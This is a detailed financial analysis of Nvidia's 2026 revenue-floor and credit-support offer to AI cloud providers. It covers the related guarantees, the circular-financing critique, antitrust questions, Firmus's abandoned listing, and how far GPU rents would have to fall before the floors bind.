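Nvidia could afford to honour the promises. The most expensive year is fiscal 2029, at $8 billion, and Nvidia generated $69.9 billion of free cash flow in the first half of fiscal 2027 alone. A more realistic worry is that it would be paying for computing that nobody wants. In the risk section of its quarterly report, Nvidia warns that it may lack "sufficient demand for, or the operational ability to use or resell", all the capacity it has agreed to buy. It also warns that weak demand or low prices could reduce its share of the clouds' revenue.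 Both would happen in the same downturn, so Nvidia would have to pay more for capacity while receiving less from the clouds.

### Nvidia's other support for data centres

Nvidia backs data centres in several other ways, and press reports often add them together. Most involve buildings and power, while the July offer covers computing capacity.

| Support | Most Nvidia could owe | When Nvidia pays |
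|---|---|---|
| July offer to AI clouds | $36 billion | Supported capacity has no other customer |
| Lease guarantees for AI clouds | $3.5 billion | A cloud defaults on its data-centre lease |
| Leases Nvidia signed for others | $20 billion | The lease begins and nobody has taken it over |
| OpenAI's site in Ohio | $105 billion | OpenAI defaults after a building is ready |
| Platforms with six investment firms | No amount set | Equipment or buildings lose more value than expected, if Nvidia has agreed to cover this |

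The first four add up to $164.5 billion, most of the total in The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. The July offer makes up a little over a fifth of the $164.5 billion.

The $3.5 billion of lease guarantees protects landlords by making Nvidia liable for the rent if a cloud stops paying it on its data centre. Nvidia's exposure shrinks as the clouds pay their rent over five to seven years, and they have put $712 million in escrow to cover part of it. A cloud could have both a lease guarantee on its building and a revenue floor on its chips.

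Nvidia signed the $20 billion of leases in its own name. They last about fifteen years and should start between fiscal 2028 and fiscal 2029. Nvidia expects to pass the leases on to other companies, but it will have to pay the rent itself if that takes longer than planned.

The Ohio guarantee is much larger and depends on one tenant, OpenAI. According to the quarterly report, it covers parts of OpenAI's lease and power payments, although Technopolis News describes it as a guarantee of construction loans. The campus will have nine data centres with 20-year leases. Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins, and Nvidia expects the first to do so in fiscal 2029. Together, the guarantees are capped at $105 billion. They end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

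If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia could take over the lease, ask the landlord to find another tenant, or start a sale. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but it might be unable to do so after a default. Nvidia takes no share of the site's revenue, but the campus will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. The final cap was well below what investors had feared after reports in July of talks about guaranteeing as much as $250 billion (Fortune, 2026).

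On 10 August Nvidia announced plans for financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The platforms aim to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. Nvidia may support the residual value for up to 25% of a project, which means it would cover part of the loss if the equipment or buildings were worth less than expected when a loan or lease ended. The July offer instead supports a cloud's income during the loan. The platforms were still preliminary in August, and the results announcement from Nvidia (2026) describes them as "subject to definitive agreements".

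Kress also told investors that Nvidia would provide credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing for another leading AI laboratory. She did not name the laboratory or give an amount, and the table above does not include this support.

### The charge of circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier usually gives its customers money to buy its products. The July offer uses Nvidia's credit rating instead of its cash. A bank lends against Nvidia's promise, the cloud spends the loan on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports a sale. If Nishball and colleagues are right that most of these clusters would not exist without the promise, Nvidia is partly creating the demand that it reports to investors. Nvidia records the revenue before it knows whether there will be demand for the computing over the next six years.

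Critics can also point out that Nvidia's promises would probably come due at the same time. In an AI downturn, the clouds would struggle to find customers and OpenAI might struggle to pay its rent. Nvidia's $99 billion of equity investments would lose value, and its chip sales, which are supposed to pay for everything else, would fall. Its credit rating could also drop just when the clouds' lenders were relying on it. These links already affect Nvidia's profits in good times, since gains on equity investments, some of them in its own customers, made up about a sixth of its pre-tax profit in the first half of fiscal 2027.

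The Information calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for these companies, though Nvidia cannot create money in a crisis as a central bank can.

In a related argument, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) notes that Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew by 13% from the previous quarter, while its other data-centre sales grew by 25%. He argues that Nvidia is funding these other buyers through longer payment terms and $581 billion of commitments, guarantees, leases and equity. The growth figures are right, but the $581 billion overstates the funding because it includes $279 billion that Nvidia has committed to its own suppliers. The longer payment terms went to investment-grade customers, and most of the clouds in the July offer are not investment-grade.

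Kress raised the criticism herself on the Nvidia call, saying "we know some will call this circular financing". She was discussing the AI laboratories, in which Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion, not the July offer, but her defence of Nvidia's support applies to both. She argued that outside lenders assess every cloud deal, that demand for computing is real, and that the chips can serve other customers if one customer fails.

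Nvidia's disclosures only partly support the claim about lenders. The banks lend their own money, so they have good reason to check that a cloud can build on time and run its data centre well. Because of Nvidia's floor, they have much less reason to check whether the cloud will find customers. Kress said lenders judge each deal "on its own merits", but those merits include Nvidia's promise. Still, the banks do not accept every deal Nvidia backs, as the slow sale of Zankore's loan shows.

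The evidence for real demand is stronger. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and other businesses reached $40.3 billion in the quarter, 138% more than a year earlier. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in three months, and it would be unlikely to commit that much if it doubted that customers would keep buying. Kress also said that every cloud's Nvidia chips were "fully utilized", but Nvidia published no utilisation figures that would let investors check this.

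Some of this demand also depends on Nvidia's own money. Kress cited more than $400 billion of venture funding for AI in the first half of 2026, about 70% of which goes to computing. Over roughly the same months, Nvidia added a net $31 billion to its holdings in private companies, so some of that funding may have come from Nvidia.

Kress expected about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year to come from laboratories that rely on its balance sheet. The rest of its chips would go to investment-grade customers "or those that are backed by one". Nvidia is itself investment-grade, and Kress did not say whether a cloud backed by Nvidia counts. If it does, the reassurance is much weaker, because Nvidia would be vouching for some of its own customers.

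Kress's point about reusable chips holds when a single customer fails. If a start-up in Melbourne goes bankrupt, Sharon AI can rent its chips to another one, because the same hardware can train and run almost any AI model. In its risk section, Nvidia warns about a general downturn, in which many clouds would look for new customers at once and rents would fall for all of them. Reusability would then do little to limit Nvidia's losses.

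The July offer is also too small to explain Nvidia's growth so far. If every cloud had the same ratio of Nvidia promises to hardware purchases as Sharon AI, the $36 billion of promises would correspond to about $13 billion of chip sales, less than 15% of one quarter's revenue. Nvidia will make most of those sales after the July quarter. The charge of circular financing fits the OpenAI arrangements better, because Nvidia is OpenAI's shareholder, supplier and guarantor, and its guarantee for that one tenant is nearly three times as large as its promises to all the clouds in the July offer.

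## July and August 2026: which providers qualify, and the dispute over their customers

Nvidia has never published the conditions an AI cloud must meet to get the offer. In its quarterly report, Nvidia says only that it works with "leading AI clouds" that buy its data-centre products. Nishball and colleagues expect each cloud to negotiate its own terms, so there may be no fixed list of conditions. In late August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had tried to control which customers the clouds could serve and had put some deals on hold.

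### What the known deals have in common

Sharon AI, Firmus and Zankore have said publicly that they use the revenue-sharing and credit-support model. The table shows what their deals suggest about who qualifies. Only the first row comes from a stated term, and the other rows are inferences from these three cases.

| Possible condition | Evidence | Does Nvidia require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying Nvidia's equipment | Nvidia's quarterly report describes this as part of the agreements | Yes |
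| Using DSX, Nvidia's data-centre design | Nvidia describes the first projects as DSX data centres | Perhaps, but its published descriptions don't say so |
| A track record as a cloud | Zankore launched only a month before it announced its loan | Probably not |
| A site with power | Firmus has the Batam campus, and Sharon AI rents space in Melbourne | In practice, though Nvidia guarantees some clouds' leases |
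| Enough money from shareholders | Lenders expect to cover only 70% to 80% of the cost | Lenders do |
| Several customers instead of one large one | Kress described the offer this way in August | Probably, at least as a preference |

Outlook Business wrote that the offer operates under the DSX platform, and listed CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale and Yotta as official DSX partners. Nvidia's July announcement names none of the six as users of the offer, so being a DSX partner is not the same as having a guarantee. On the August earnings call, Kress said that DSX designs help AI clouds in general open faster and produce tokens more cheaply. Lenders may care about the design more than Nvidia does, since they bear most of the risk of delays and breakdowns.

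An existing relationship with Nvidia seems to help, as Nvidia was already a shareholder in Firmus and had helped to launch Zankore. But the published descriptions don't list a particular partner status as a requirement, and it would be hard to call Zankore a "leading" AI cloud, because it had not yet opened a data centre.

All three deals are in Australia or Indonesia. Kress said one reason Nvidia likes regional clouds is that a country will allocate land and power to a local company "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler". Location probably isn't a condition, though, and the unannounced agreements that Nishball and colleagues mention could be anywhere.

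Nvidia also has to ration its chips. Kress expected supply to limit sales until at least the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. A cloud that resembles Sharon AI and meets every condition in the table might therefore still not get an agreement, because Nvidia may prefer to send the chips elsewhere.

### The customers Nvidia has in mind

In its July announcement, NVIDIA said the offer would open up computing to start-ups, model builders, enterprises, research organisations and "regional AI players". The August quarterly report has almost the same list, but replaces the last group with "sovereign customers", meaning governments and organisations that build AI for them. Neither list includes hyperscalers.

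Nvidia named three companies as examples of demand: Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI. All three run AI models for other businesses. They are small compared with Microsoft or Google, but Kress told investors that Together AI was one of nearly 20 AI companies with more than $1 billion in annualised revenue. Renting all 40,000 of Sharon AI's supported chips at $4 per GPU-hour would cost $1.4 billion a year, which would be hard for a company of that size to afford. If each customer took 4,000 or 5,000 chips, as in Manning's example, eight to ten customers would fill the Melbourne site.

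A cloud that can already borrow against a hyperscaler's long contract would be giving up revenue for a guarantee it doesn't need. Suppose the customer pays a fixed $4.00 per GPU-hour for six years. With the average floor of $2.36 and the 40% share that Nishball and colleagues assume, Nvidia would take about 66 cents per GPU-hour on average, or about $230 million a year for 40,000 chips.

Nishball and colleagues add that taking Nvidia's guarantee and then signing a customer for six years would be "against the spirit" of the programme, because it wouldn't help customers who want shorter rentals. But Sharon AI plans to sign customers for three to five years, which suggests that Nvidia tolerates fairly long contracts. Kress also contrasted the offer with giving all the capacity to one customer, and emphasised "many diverse offtakers" more than short terms.

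The harder case is a cloud whose one large customer, such as an AI laboratory, has a weak credit rating. This cloud does need a guarantee, and it might prefer having a single customer because serving one company takes less work than serving ten. That is riskier for Nvidia, which could have to pay for the entire supported capacity at once if the customer fails. It would also leave none of that capacity for start-ups to rent.

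Nvidia has a similar problem with hyperscalers, which often rent from AI clouds. Kress listed hyperscalers "purchasing capacity to supplement their own buildouts" among the reasons for Nvidia's growing sales to AI clouds. Without some limit on who can rent, a cloud could use Nvidia's guarantee to get a loan, build a cluster, and rent all of it to Microsoft. Nvidia would have taken on the risk without reaching any of the customers the offer was meant for.

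### The reported pause

According to a Reuters summary, the Wall Street Journal reported on 27 August, citing people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia had paused some of the deals and had annoyed potential partners in the early weeks by seeking too much control. Nvidia reportedly told some customers that they could rent the chips only to approved companies, and signalled that it would prefer several smaller AI firms to one large one.

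Some Nvidia employees also told current and potential customers that the programme could attract antitrust scrutiny, and that it was a sensitive question how far Nvidia could dictate its customers' business. Employees don't usually tell customers such things, and any regulator that investigated the offer could ask those customers what they heard.

The pause came before Nvidia's earnings call on Wednesday 26 August, although the story came out the day after the call. The Journal wrote that Nvidia had stepped back "last week", which would be the week of 17 August. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* also places the pause days before the call.

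If the Journal is right, Kress presented the offer to investors as a source of billions in revenue about a week after Nvidia had put part of it on hold. She did not mention a pause when she described the offer. The $36 billion of commitments that Nvidia disclosed that day doesn't show whether there was one, because it is a total as of 26 July and would not reflect a halt in negotiating new deals in August.

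In a one-sentence response, an Nvidia spokesperson said that the business model introduced in July "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware called this a denial in its headline, but its article noted that the Journal had not claimed Nvidia was abandoning the programme. Nvidia's statement is about the model as a whole and doesn't address whether any particular deal was on hold. A company rewriting its terms might well stop signing contracts on the old ones in the meantime. "Continues to evolve" also fits the Journal's report that Nvidia might revamp the programme or fold it into another one.

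Nobody has named the paused deals. TNW noted that neither Sharon AI nor Firmus had said whether its agreement was among them. The paused deals seem more likely to be ones still under negotiation, because Nvidia can't simply suspend a promise it has signed. Zankore announced its loan in September and described the same model, so at least one deal went ahead after the reported pause. However, Nvidia and Zankore had not settled their final terms by December.

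A long pause would mostly hurt the clouds still waiting for an agreement. TNW pointed out that hyperscalers can keep buying chips as usual, while the pause removes a source of financing for the companies least able to find another.

### Whether clouds can choose their customers

The reported approval rule conflicts with what Nishball and colleagues wrote on 6 July, that clouds are "free to rent to any other customer they would like" and can decide how long each contract lasts. Nvidia's quarterly report is closer to their account. It states that clouds can leave Nvidia for better-paying customers and mentions no requirement that Nvidia approve those customers.

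Both accounts could be true. The Journal wrote that Nvidia told "some customers" about the rule, and since each cloud negotiates separately, others may never have faced it. Nvidia might also have asked for approval rights during negotiations and dropped them when clouds objected. Or the contracts might let a cloud switch from Nvidia to another customer whenever it likes, provided that customer is on an approved list. The quarterly report is a short summary and could easily omit this condition.

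The second explanation seems most likely. The Journal dated the friction to the programme's first weeks and described the objectors as potential partners, which suggests they were disputing terms they had not yet accepted. But the Journal's sources are anonymous, SemiAnalysis does not say which contracts its account comes from, and nobody outside the deals has published the relevant clause.

The reported preference for smaller firms might influence which clouds get an agreement, but a cloud could still sign a large customer later without breaching its contract. Under an approval rule, signing that customer could be a breach. A lender would then want to know whether Nvidia could cancel the floor, because a guarantee that could be lost this way is worth much less.

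Nvidia would have ordinary commercial reasons for a rule. It pays if customers disappear, so it has an interest in whether they can afford their contracts. The known projects are also outside the United States, and Nvidia may want to know who is using its chips there because of American export controls. Nvidia has not publicly given either reason.

The revenue formula gives Nvidia a financial reason not to refuse customers often. In the first-year example from Nishball and colleagues, turning away a customer who pays $6.75 per GPU-hour would cost Nvidia its $1.23 share. If nobody else wanted the chip, Nvidia would also owe the cloud $3.68.

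But if another customer was waiting and would pay $6.50, the refusal would cost Nvidia only 10 cents per GPU-hour and the cloud 15 cents. In a market as tight as that of mid-2026, Nvidia could turn customers away at little cost to itself. The cloud would bear more than half of the loss, which helps explain why the clouds objected. The rule would therefore matter most while chips are scarce, and Nvidia would probably approve almost anyone in a downturn.

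Kress told investors that Nvidia is "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud", partly because it doesn't own a cloud. Nvidia could be neutral between clouds and still favour some of their customers, but a cloud that loses its best customer because of Nvidia's approval rule is unlikely to see Nvidia as neutral.

### When restrictions on customers break competition law

When a supplier limits whom its buyers can serve, US courts generally apply the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The Supreme Court made many such limits automatically illegal in a 1967 case about Schwinn bicycles, but it reversed that rule ten years later in a case about Sylvania televisions. American law also forbids a company with monopoly power from protecting or extending it by shutting out rivals, though having that power is legal in itself.

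European Union law is stricter and generally treats a ban on selling to certain customers as a serious restriction, with exceptions for some kinds of exclusive and selective distribution. Many supply agreements are exempt, but only if the supplier and the buyer each have no more than 30% of their markets, and Nvidia's share of the AI chip market is far higher. A dominant company also has a special responsibility not to distort competition, so a rule that would be harmless in a small chipmaker's contracts could be unlawful in Nvidia's. The European Commission can fine violators up to 10% of their worldwide annual revenue.

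Both American and European authorities would have to show an effect on their own markets, and the three known projects are in Australia and Indonesia. Showing such an effect might not be difficult if the clouds' customers are American or European start-ups. Australian law also forbids suppliers from restricting whom a buyer can resupply if the restriction substantially reduces competition.

For the July offer, the outcome would probably depend on these facts:

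- **Why Nvidia refuses customers.** A check on whether a start-up can pay its bills, or on whether export rules allow it to use the chips, would be easy to defend. Refusing companies because they also use AMD's chips would not.
- **Whether the clouds can buy rival chips.** For the OpenAI campus in Ohio, Nvidia gets near-exclusive use of the site in exchange for its guarantees. Its description of the agreements with AI clouds has no such term, but the contracts are private.
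- **Whether a cloud can refuse the offer and still get chips.** The offer is optional on paper. If Nvidia gave scarce chips first to clouds that accepted its conditions, refusing might not be a realistic choice.
- **How much of the market the agreements cover.** At Sharon AI's ratio of guarantee to power, Nvidia's $36 billion would cover about 530 megawatts. Kress expected AI clouds to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, so this would be less than 7% of it.

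A case under the American rule of reason looks weak for now, because it would be hard to show that restrictions on a part of the market as small as the last figure harm competition overall. Nvidia's position is weaker in Europe, where a regulator may not have to prove as much about the effects. The share would also grow if Nvidia expanded the programme as it originally intended.

Nvidia's best argument for the rule is that spreading chips among start-ups gives more companies access to computing, which is good for competition. But the rule does this by keeping out hyperscalers, which design chips that compete with Nvidia's, and that is the best argument against it. Nishball and colleagues describe reducing Nvidia's dependence on those companies as one of the programme's aims. A regulator would want to know whether Nvidia made each refusal to widen access to computing or to reduce that dependence.

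Nvidia could avoid much of this problem by limiting any one customer to, for example, a quarter of the supported capacity and requiring a minimum credit quality. The cloud would then choose its own customers within published limits, and Nvidia would still be protected if a single large customer failed. Courts and regulators often ask whether a less restrictive rule would have worked, so this alternative would count against a general right to approve customers.

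Another possible concern is that floors at many clouds could keep rental prices from falling as far in a downturn, because a cloud has no reason to rent out a chip for less than Nvidia would pay. The European Union treats an order not to charge less than a set price as a serious restriction, but Nvidia's floor is different because a cloud may be free to charge less. In mid-2026 rents were well above the known floors, so the effect was hypothetical.

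### What regulators have done

TNW reported on 28 August that no regulator had opened an inquiry into the programme and that none seemed imminent. The US Justice Department has since increased its scrutiny of Nvidia, but none of the reports below says that officials are investigating the July offer.

The investigation closest to this dispute is the Justice Department's, which began under President Biden. According to two people familiar with it, cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the department has spent years examining Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. That would be broad enough to include a demand by Nvidia to approve the clouds' customers. Nvidia also faces an antitrust investigation in France.

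鲍's Chinese-language article on the same Reuters story, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, says officials looking into the alleged pressure are asking whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations of chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. This is similar to the question of whether clouds can really refuse the July offer, since in both cases Nvidia would be using scarce chips to win agreement to something else. 鲍 notes that an investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit.

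In September, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Justice Department officials were also examining whether Nvidia had licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder to avoid a merger review. By late October, they were asking whether buying Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, would let Nvidia control an important channel for distributing AI.

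The news site Semafor described three Justice Department investigations, but 杨 (2026), in *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查*, explains that only one, an antitrust investigation, is directly about Nvidia. The others are about two technology companies, Megaspeed and Supermicro. Some headlines in November made the investigations sound broader than they were. Nieuws.nl's *Nvidia dreigt met onderzoeken van Amerikaanse justitie* (2026) relayed Semafor's report that Nvidia could face several investigations. Semafor found no sign that the department planned criminal charges against Nvidia or Huang, and neither Nvidia nor the department commented.

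## September to December 2026: the offer under market pressure

In October 2026 investors lost confidence in AI clouds. Firmus abandoned its share listing, and shares in several larger clouds fell sharply. The sell-off tested whether clouds could raise money, but it couldn't show whether Nvidia would pay for unused chips, because Sharon AI, Firmus and Zankore didn't plan to open their Nvidia-supported data centres until 2027.

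### Firmus's abandoned listing

On 9 October Firmus called off what would have been the second-largest listing in Australian history. The company blamed volatile markets and said it would look for private investors instead (trend.at, *Firmus sagt Börsengang in Australien ab*, 2026). Days earlier it had signalled strong demand (Levi, *Nvidia-backed AI startup Firmus abruptly cancels $5 billion IPO*, 2026).

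Firmus had wanted to raise as much as $5.5 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia has put $170bn on the line for neoclouds* (Dina, 2026). (*Hero to zero* (The Queenslander, 2026) gives $7 billion, presumably in Australian dollars.) The listing would have valued the company at about $30 billion, more than five times its valuation in April. John Pearce, the investment chief of a large Australian pension fund that chose not to invest, liked the company's story but said it "doesn't have a compelling valuation".

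The valuation mattered because Firmus needed so much money. At $30 billion, selling $5.5 billion of shares would have given new investors about 18% of the company. At April's valuation, they would have received half of it for the same sum.

Nvidia's floor could not solve this problem. If a complete cluster costs $80,000 per chip, the estimate used earlier for bank loans, Batam's 170,000 chips would cost about $13.6 billion. Lenders who relied on the floor might provide three quarters of that, leaving shareholders to find $3.4 billion. The listing would have covered this and left about $2 billion for other sites. Without it, Firmus had only the $1.35 billion it had raised by April, which had to cover all its projects. A higher floor would help a little, but lenders want shareholders to have money at risk however good the guarantee is.

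Parekh (2026), in *Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*, makes the same distinction between Nvidia's two kinds of help. Nvidia's equity investments help pay for the part of a project that lenders won't finance in full, while its guarantees and promises to buy capacity make it easier to borrow the rest.

Nvidia may end up providing both to Firmus. The Information reported in October, citing people familiar with the talks, that Nvidia was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. If Nvidia put in $500 million and all of it went to Batam, the money would cover the shareholders' part for about 25,000 chips, or 15% of the campus, and Firmus would still need other investors.

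Such an investment would also make it harder for Nvidia to rebut the charge of circular financing. It would be giving cash, as well as the backing of its credit rating, to a company that will spend much of that cash on Nvidia's chips. It would also be doing so after independent investors had refused to pay the price Firmus wanted.

### Borrowing during the sell-off

Sharon AI had better timing. It raised most of its money in June, and its GPU-backed loan was public by 1 October. It still has to install the Melbourne chips and raise most of the debt for them, and lenders may now be more cautious.

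In one week in October, shares in CoreWeave and two other AI clouds, Nebius and IREN, fell by 15% to 20%, according to Parekh. Yields on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%, compared with about 10% on its unsecured bonds in July. Zankore, a much newer company, had arranged its loan in September at roughly 7%, backed by Nvidia's promise. Its banks had trouble selling parts of that loan. The reported reasons are specific to Zankore, but October was also a bad time to sell.

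Nvidia's floor is worth more to a cloud when the gap between guaranteed and unguaranteed borrowing rates is wider, but the interest saved might still not cover the revenue share. On a $500 million loan for 10,000 chips, borrowing at 7% instead of 15% would save $40 million in the first year. If those chips rented for $6.75 per GPU-hour, Nvidia would take about $108 million at the 40% share that Nishball and colleagues assume.

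Nvidia was also looking for more lenders. *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report of those talks in late September. Insurers could provide more debt, but Firmus needed equity more immediately.

Huang told CNBC on 22 October that demand for AI clouds was "off the charts", and EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026) notes that he also said they had difficulty raising capital. A cloud can have customers waiting and still be unable to persuade shareholders that it is worth $30 billion.

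### The $170 billion and $530 billion totals

The day after Huang's interview, several outlets repeated The Information's calculation that Nvidia had put more than $170 billion "on the line for neoclouds". The total combines up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments as of July with more than $7 billion that Nvidia had invested or agreed to invest in AI clouds.

The July offer's $36 billion is about 21% of this total. The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus is 61%, though OpenAI is an AI laboratory, not a neocloud. The $20 billion of leases that Nvidia signed itself and hopes to pass on is another 12%.

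Excluding the Ohio guarantee and those leases, about $46.5 billion remains, and the July offer makes up more than three quarters of it. So although the offer is a small part of the headline figure, it is most of what Nvidia has specifically promised to AI clouds.

Tom's Hardware published a larger figure on 16 November, in *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. The headline is misleading because the article is mostly about commitments to suppliers, which bring Nvidia parts it can build into products and sell.

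The article cites SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments rose by nearly $250 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory. That doesn't match the July quarter, when they rose by $160 billion to the $279 billion that Peddie reports in *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27*. The larger increase may have come in the following quarter, since adding nearly $250 billion to $279 billion gives almost exactly $530 billion. If so, the whole $530 billion would be supply and capacity commitments and would include none of the July offer.

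If the $530 billion instead combines all of Nvidia's commitments at their July values, supply commitments make up more than half of it and the July offer about 7%. Either way, the total is a poor measure of what Nvidia might owe AI clouds.

### November's results and the change of chief executive

Nvidia's sales grew despite the clouds' trouble. On 17 November it reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, 20% more than in the previous quarter.

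Nvidia's guarantees also rose, from $108.5 billion the previous quarter to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The earlier total comprised the $105 billion Ohio guarantee and $3.5 billion of lease guarantees for AI clouds. The Ohio limit was still $105 billion in October, so guarantees other than Ohio had grown from $3.5 billion to $13 billion.

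The $118 billion appears to exclude the July offer, because it covers only payments Nvidia would make to third parties if its partners defaulted. Nvidia counted the $36 billion separately in August, and new agreements such as Zankore's would have increased that amount since.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had paid nothing on the guarantees by that date. This is weak evidence that they are safe, because most of them cover buildings that do not exist yet. The lack of payments on the floors is also weak evidence, because Nvidia's August schedule for the $36 billion has no payments before February 2027. Nvidia probably hasn't collected much shared revenue either, because the three announced projects have not opened yet.

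Huang resigned on 12 November, and Kress became interim chief executive. Nvidia said then that its board expected customer commitments to continue "without interruption". Huang had returned by 25 November.

Kress's tone changed during those two weeks, but her remarks did not alter how the floor or the revenue share works. She told analysts that Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies to help with financing. According to Technopolis News, she described the conditions on the OpenAI guarantee as a clarification of existing terms, not a new policy.

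Kress may already have been cautious before her promotion. Technopolis News cites reports that she had resisted some of Huang's larger deals and cut the OpenAI guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion. But she also co-wrote the July announcement, so there is little reason to think she opposed the offer to AI clouds. Dina (2026), in *‘I don’t even need you guys’*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Huang had also begun to pull back on financing before he left, so some of that caution may remain after his return.

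If Nvidia became choosier about equity investments but kept offering floors, clouds like Firmus could lose the most. They would still get help with their debt but would have to raise all their equity elsewhere.

### How far rents would have to fall

Nvidia's own figures show that GPU rental prices rose before the sell-off. In an August post about its financing platforms, Nvidia wrote that the price of a one-year H100 rental rose from about $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The median price of an H100 rental without a commitment rose from roughly $2.00 to $2.70 between October 2025 and June 2026. Nvidia gave a range of $5.30 to $7.05 for the newer B200.

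Nvidia chose these figures to persuade investors that its chips hold their value, and it also chose the starting month. But the figures are broadly consistent with prices for similar chips from Sharon AI and from Nishball and colleagues, which are also in the table below. Longer contracts are cheaper because the customer takes on more of the risk that rents will fall.

The table compares these prices with the hypothetical floor from Nishball and colleagues. For longer contracts, the fair comparison is with the average floor over the contract's term.

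| Rental | Price per GPU-hour | Floor over the same period | Fall needed to reach the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, top of Nvidia's range | $7.05 | $3.68 | 48% |
| GB300, a year or less | $6.75 | $3.68 | 45% |
| B200, bottom of Nvidia's range | $5.30 | $3.68 | 31% |
| B300, five years | $4.16 | $2.56 | 38% |
| GB300, six years | $4.00 | $2.36 | 41% |

Prices for new customers would therefore have to fall by roughly 30% to 50% before most clouds would do better by leaving their chips to Nvidia. A return to October 2025 levels would cut one-year H100 rents by 28%. The same percentage fall would take the cheapest B200 rental to $3.83, just above the first-year floor.

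Nvidia might have to pay sooner in the first year, when the floor is highest. If the price of six-year contracts fell from $4.00 to $3.50, a cloud could let Nvidia take its chips at $3.68 for a year and then sign a customer. The cloud would risk prices falling further during that year, and its contract might forbid it from waiting.

After the first year, how fast the price falls matters more, because the floor also drops by about 18% a year. If the short-term GB300 price started at $6.75 and fell by 25% a year, it would stay above the floor for all six years. At 30% a year, it would fall below the floor in the fifth year, and at 40%, in the third.

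If market rents fell below the floor, Nvidia would not necessarily lose much. With rents falling by 30% a year, it would pay $1.65 an hour in the fifth year for a chip that it could rent out for $1.62. With rents falling by 40% a year, it would lose 55 cents an hour per chip in the fourth year, or about $190 million that year for 40,000 chips. It would lose much more on chips that nobody wanted at any price, and a cloud could have some of those even while average rents were high.

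The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, gives a rough idea of what an older chip can earn. The hypothetical floor for a GB300 in its fourth year is $2.01. Rental prices for H100s of about that age rose from below this floor in October 2025 to above it in March 2026. A GB300 is more powerful and should earn more at the same age.

### What newer chips could do to rents

Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, had started shipping by the November results. Customers who can choose between generations will compare the cost of doing the same work on each. If a Vera Rubin chip did three times the work of a GB300 and rented for $10 an hour (illustrative figures), a GB300 would have to rent for $3.33 or less to compete, which is below the first-year floor. If the newer chip rented for $12, a GB300 could rent for $4.00, which is above the floor.

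Nvidia argues that older chips keep their value because software updates make them more productive, and points out that customers still rent the A100, which it introduced in 2020. But updates also improve newer chips, so they don't necessarily narrow the gap between old and new. The rise in H100 rents is better evidence that older chips keep their value, because it happened while Nvidia was selling large numbers of Blackwell chips. When computing is scarce, customers rent old chips as well as new ones.

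That protection depends on the scarcity lasting. Kress expected supply to limit Nvidia's sales until at least January 2028, but Sharon AI's floor should run into 2033. Sharon AI is also more exposed than Firmus because its GB300s will already be a generation behind when it installs them, while many of Firmus's chips will be Vera Rubin. Contracts would fix Sharon AI's rents for three to five years, provided it signs them before prices fall.

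The squeeze on the clouds' finances could help keep rents up. If companies like Firmus can't raise equity, they will install fewer chips, and the chips already running will face less competition. Nvidia would then be less likely to have to pay under the floors it has signed, but it would also sell fewer chips to AI clouds and have less revenue to share.
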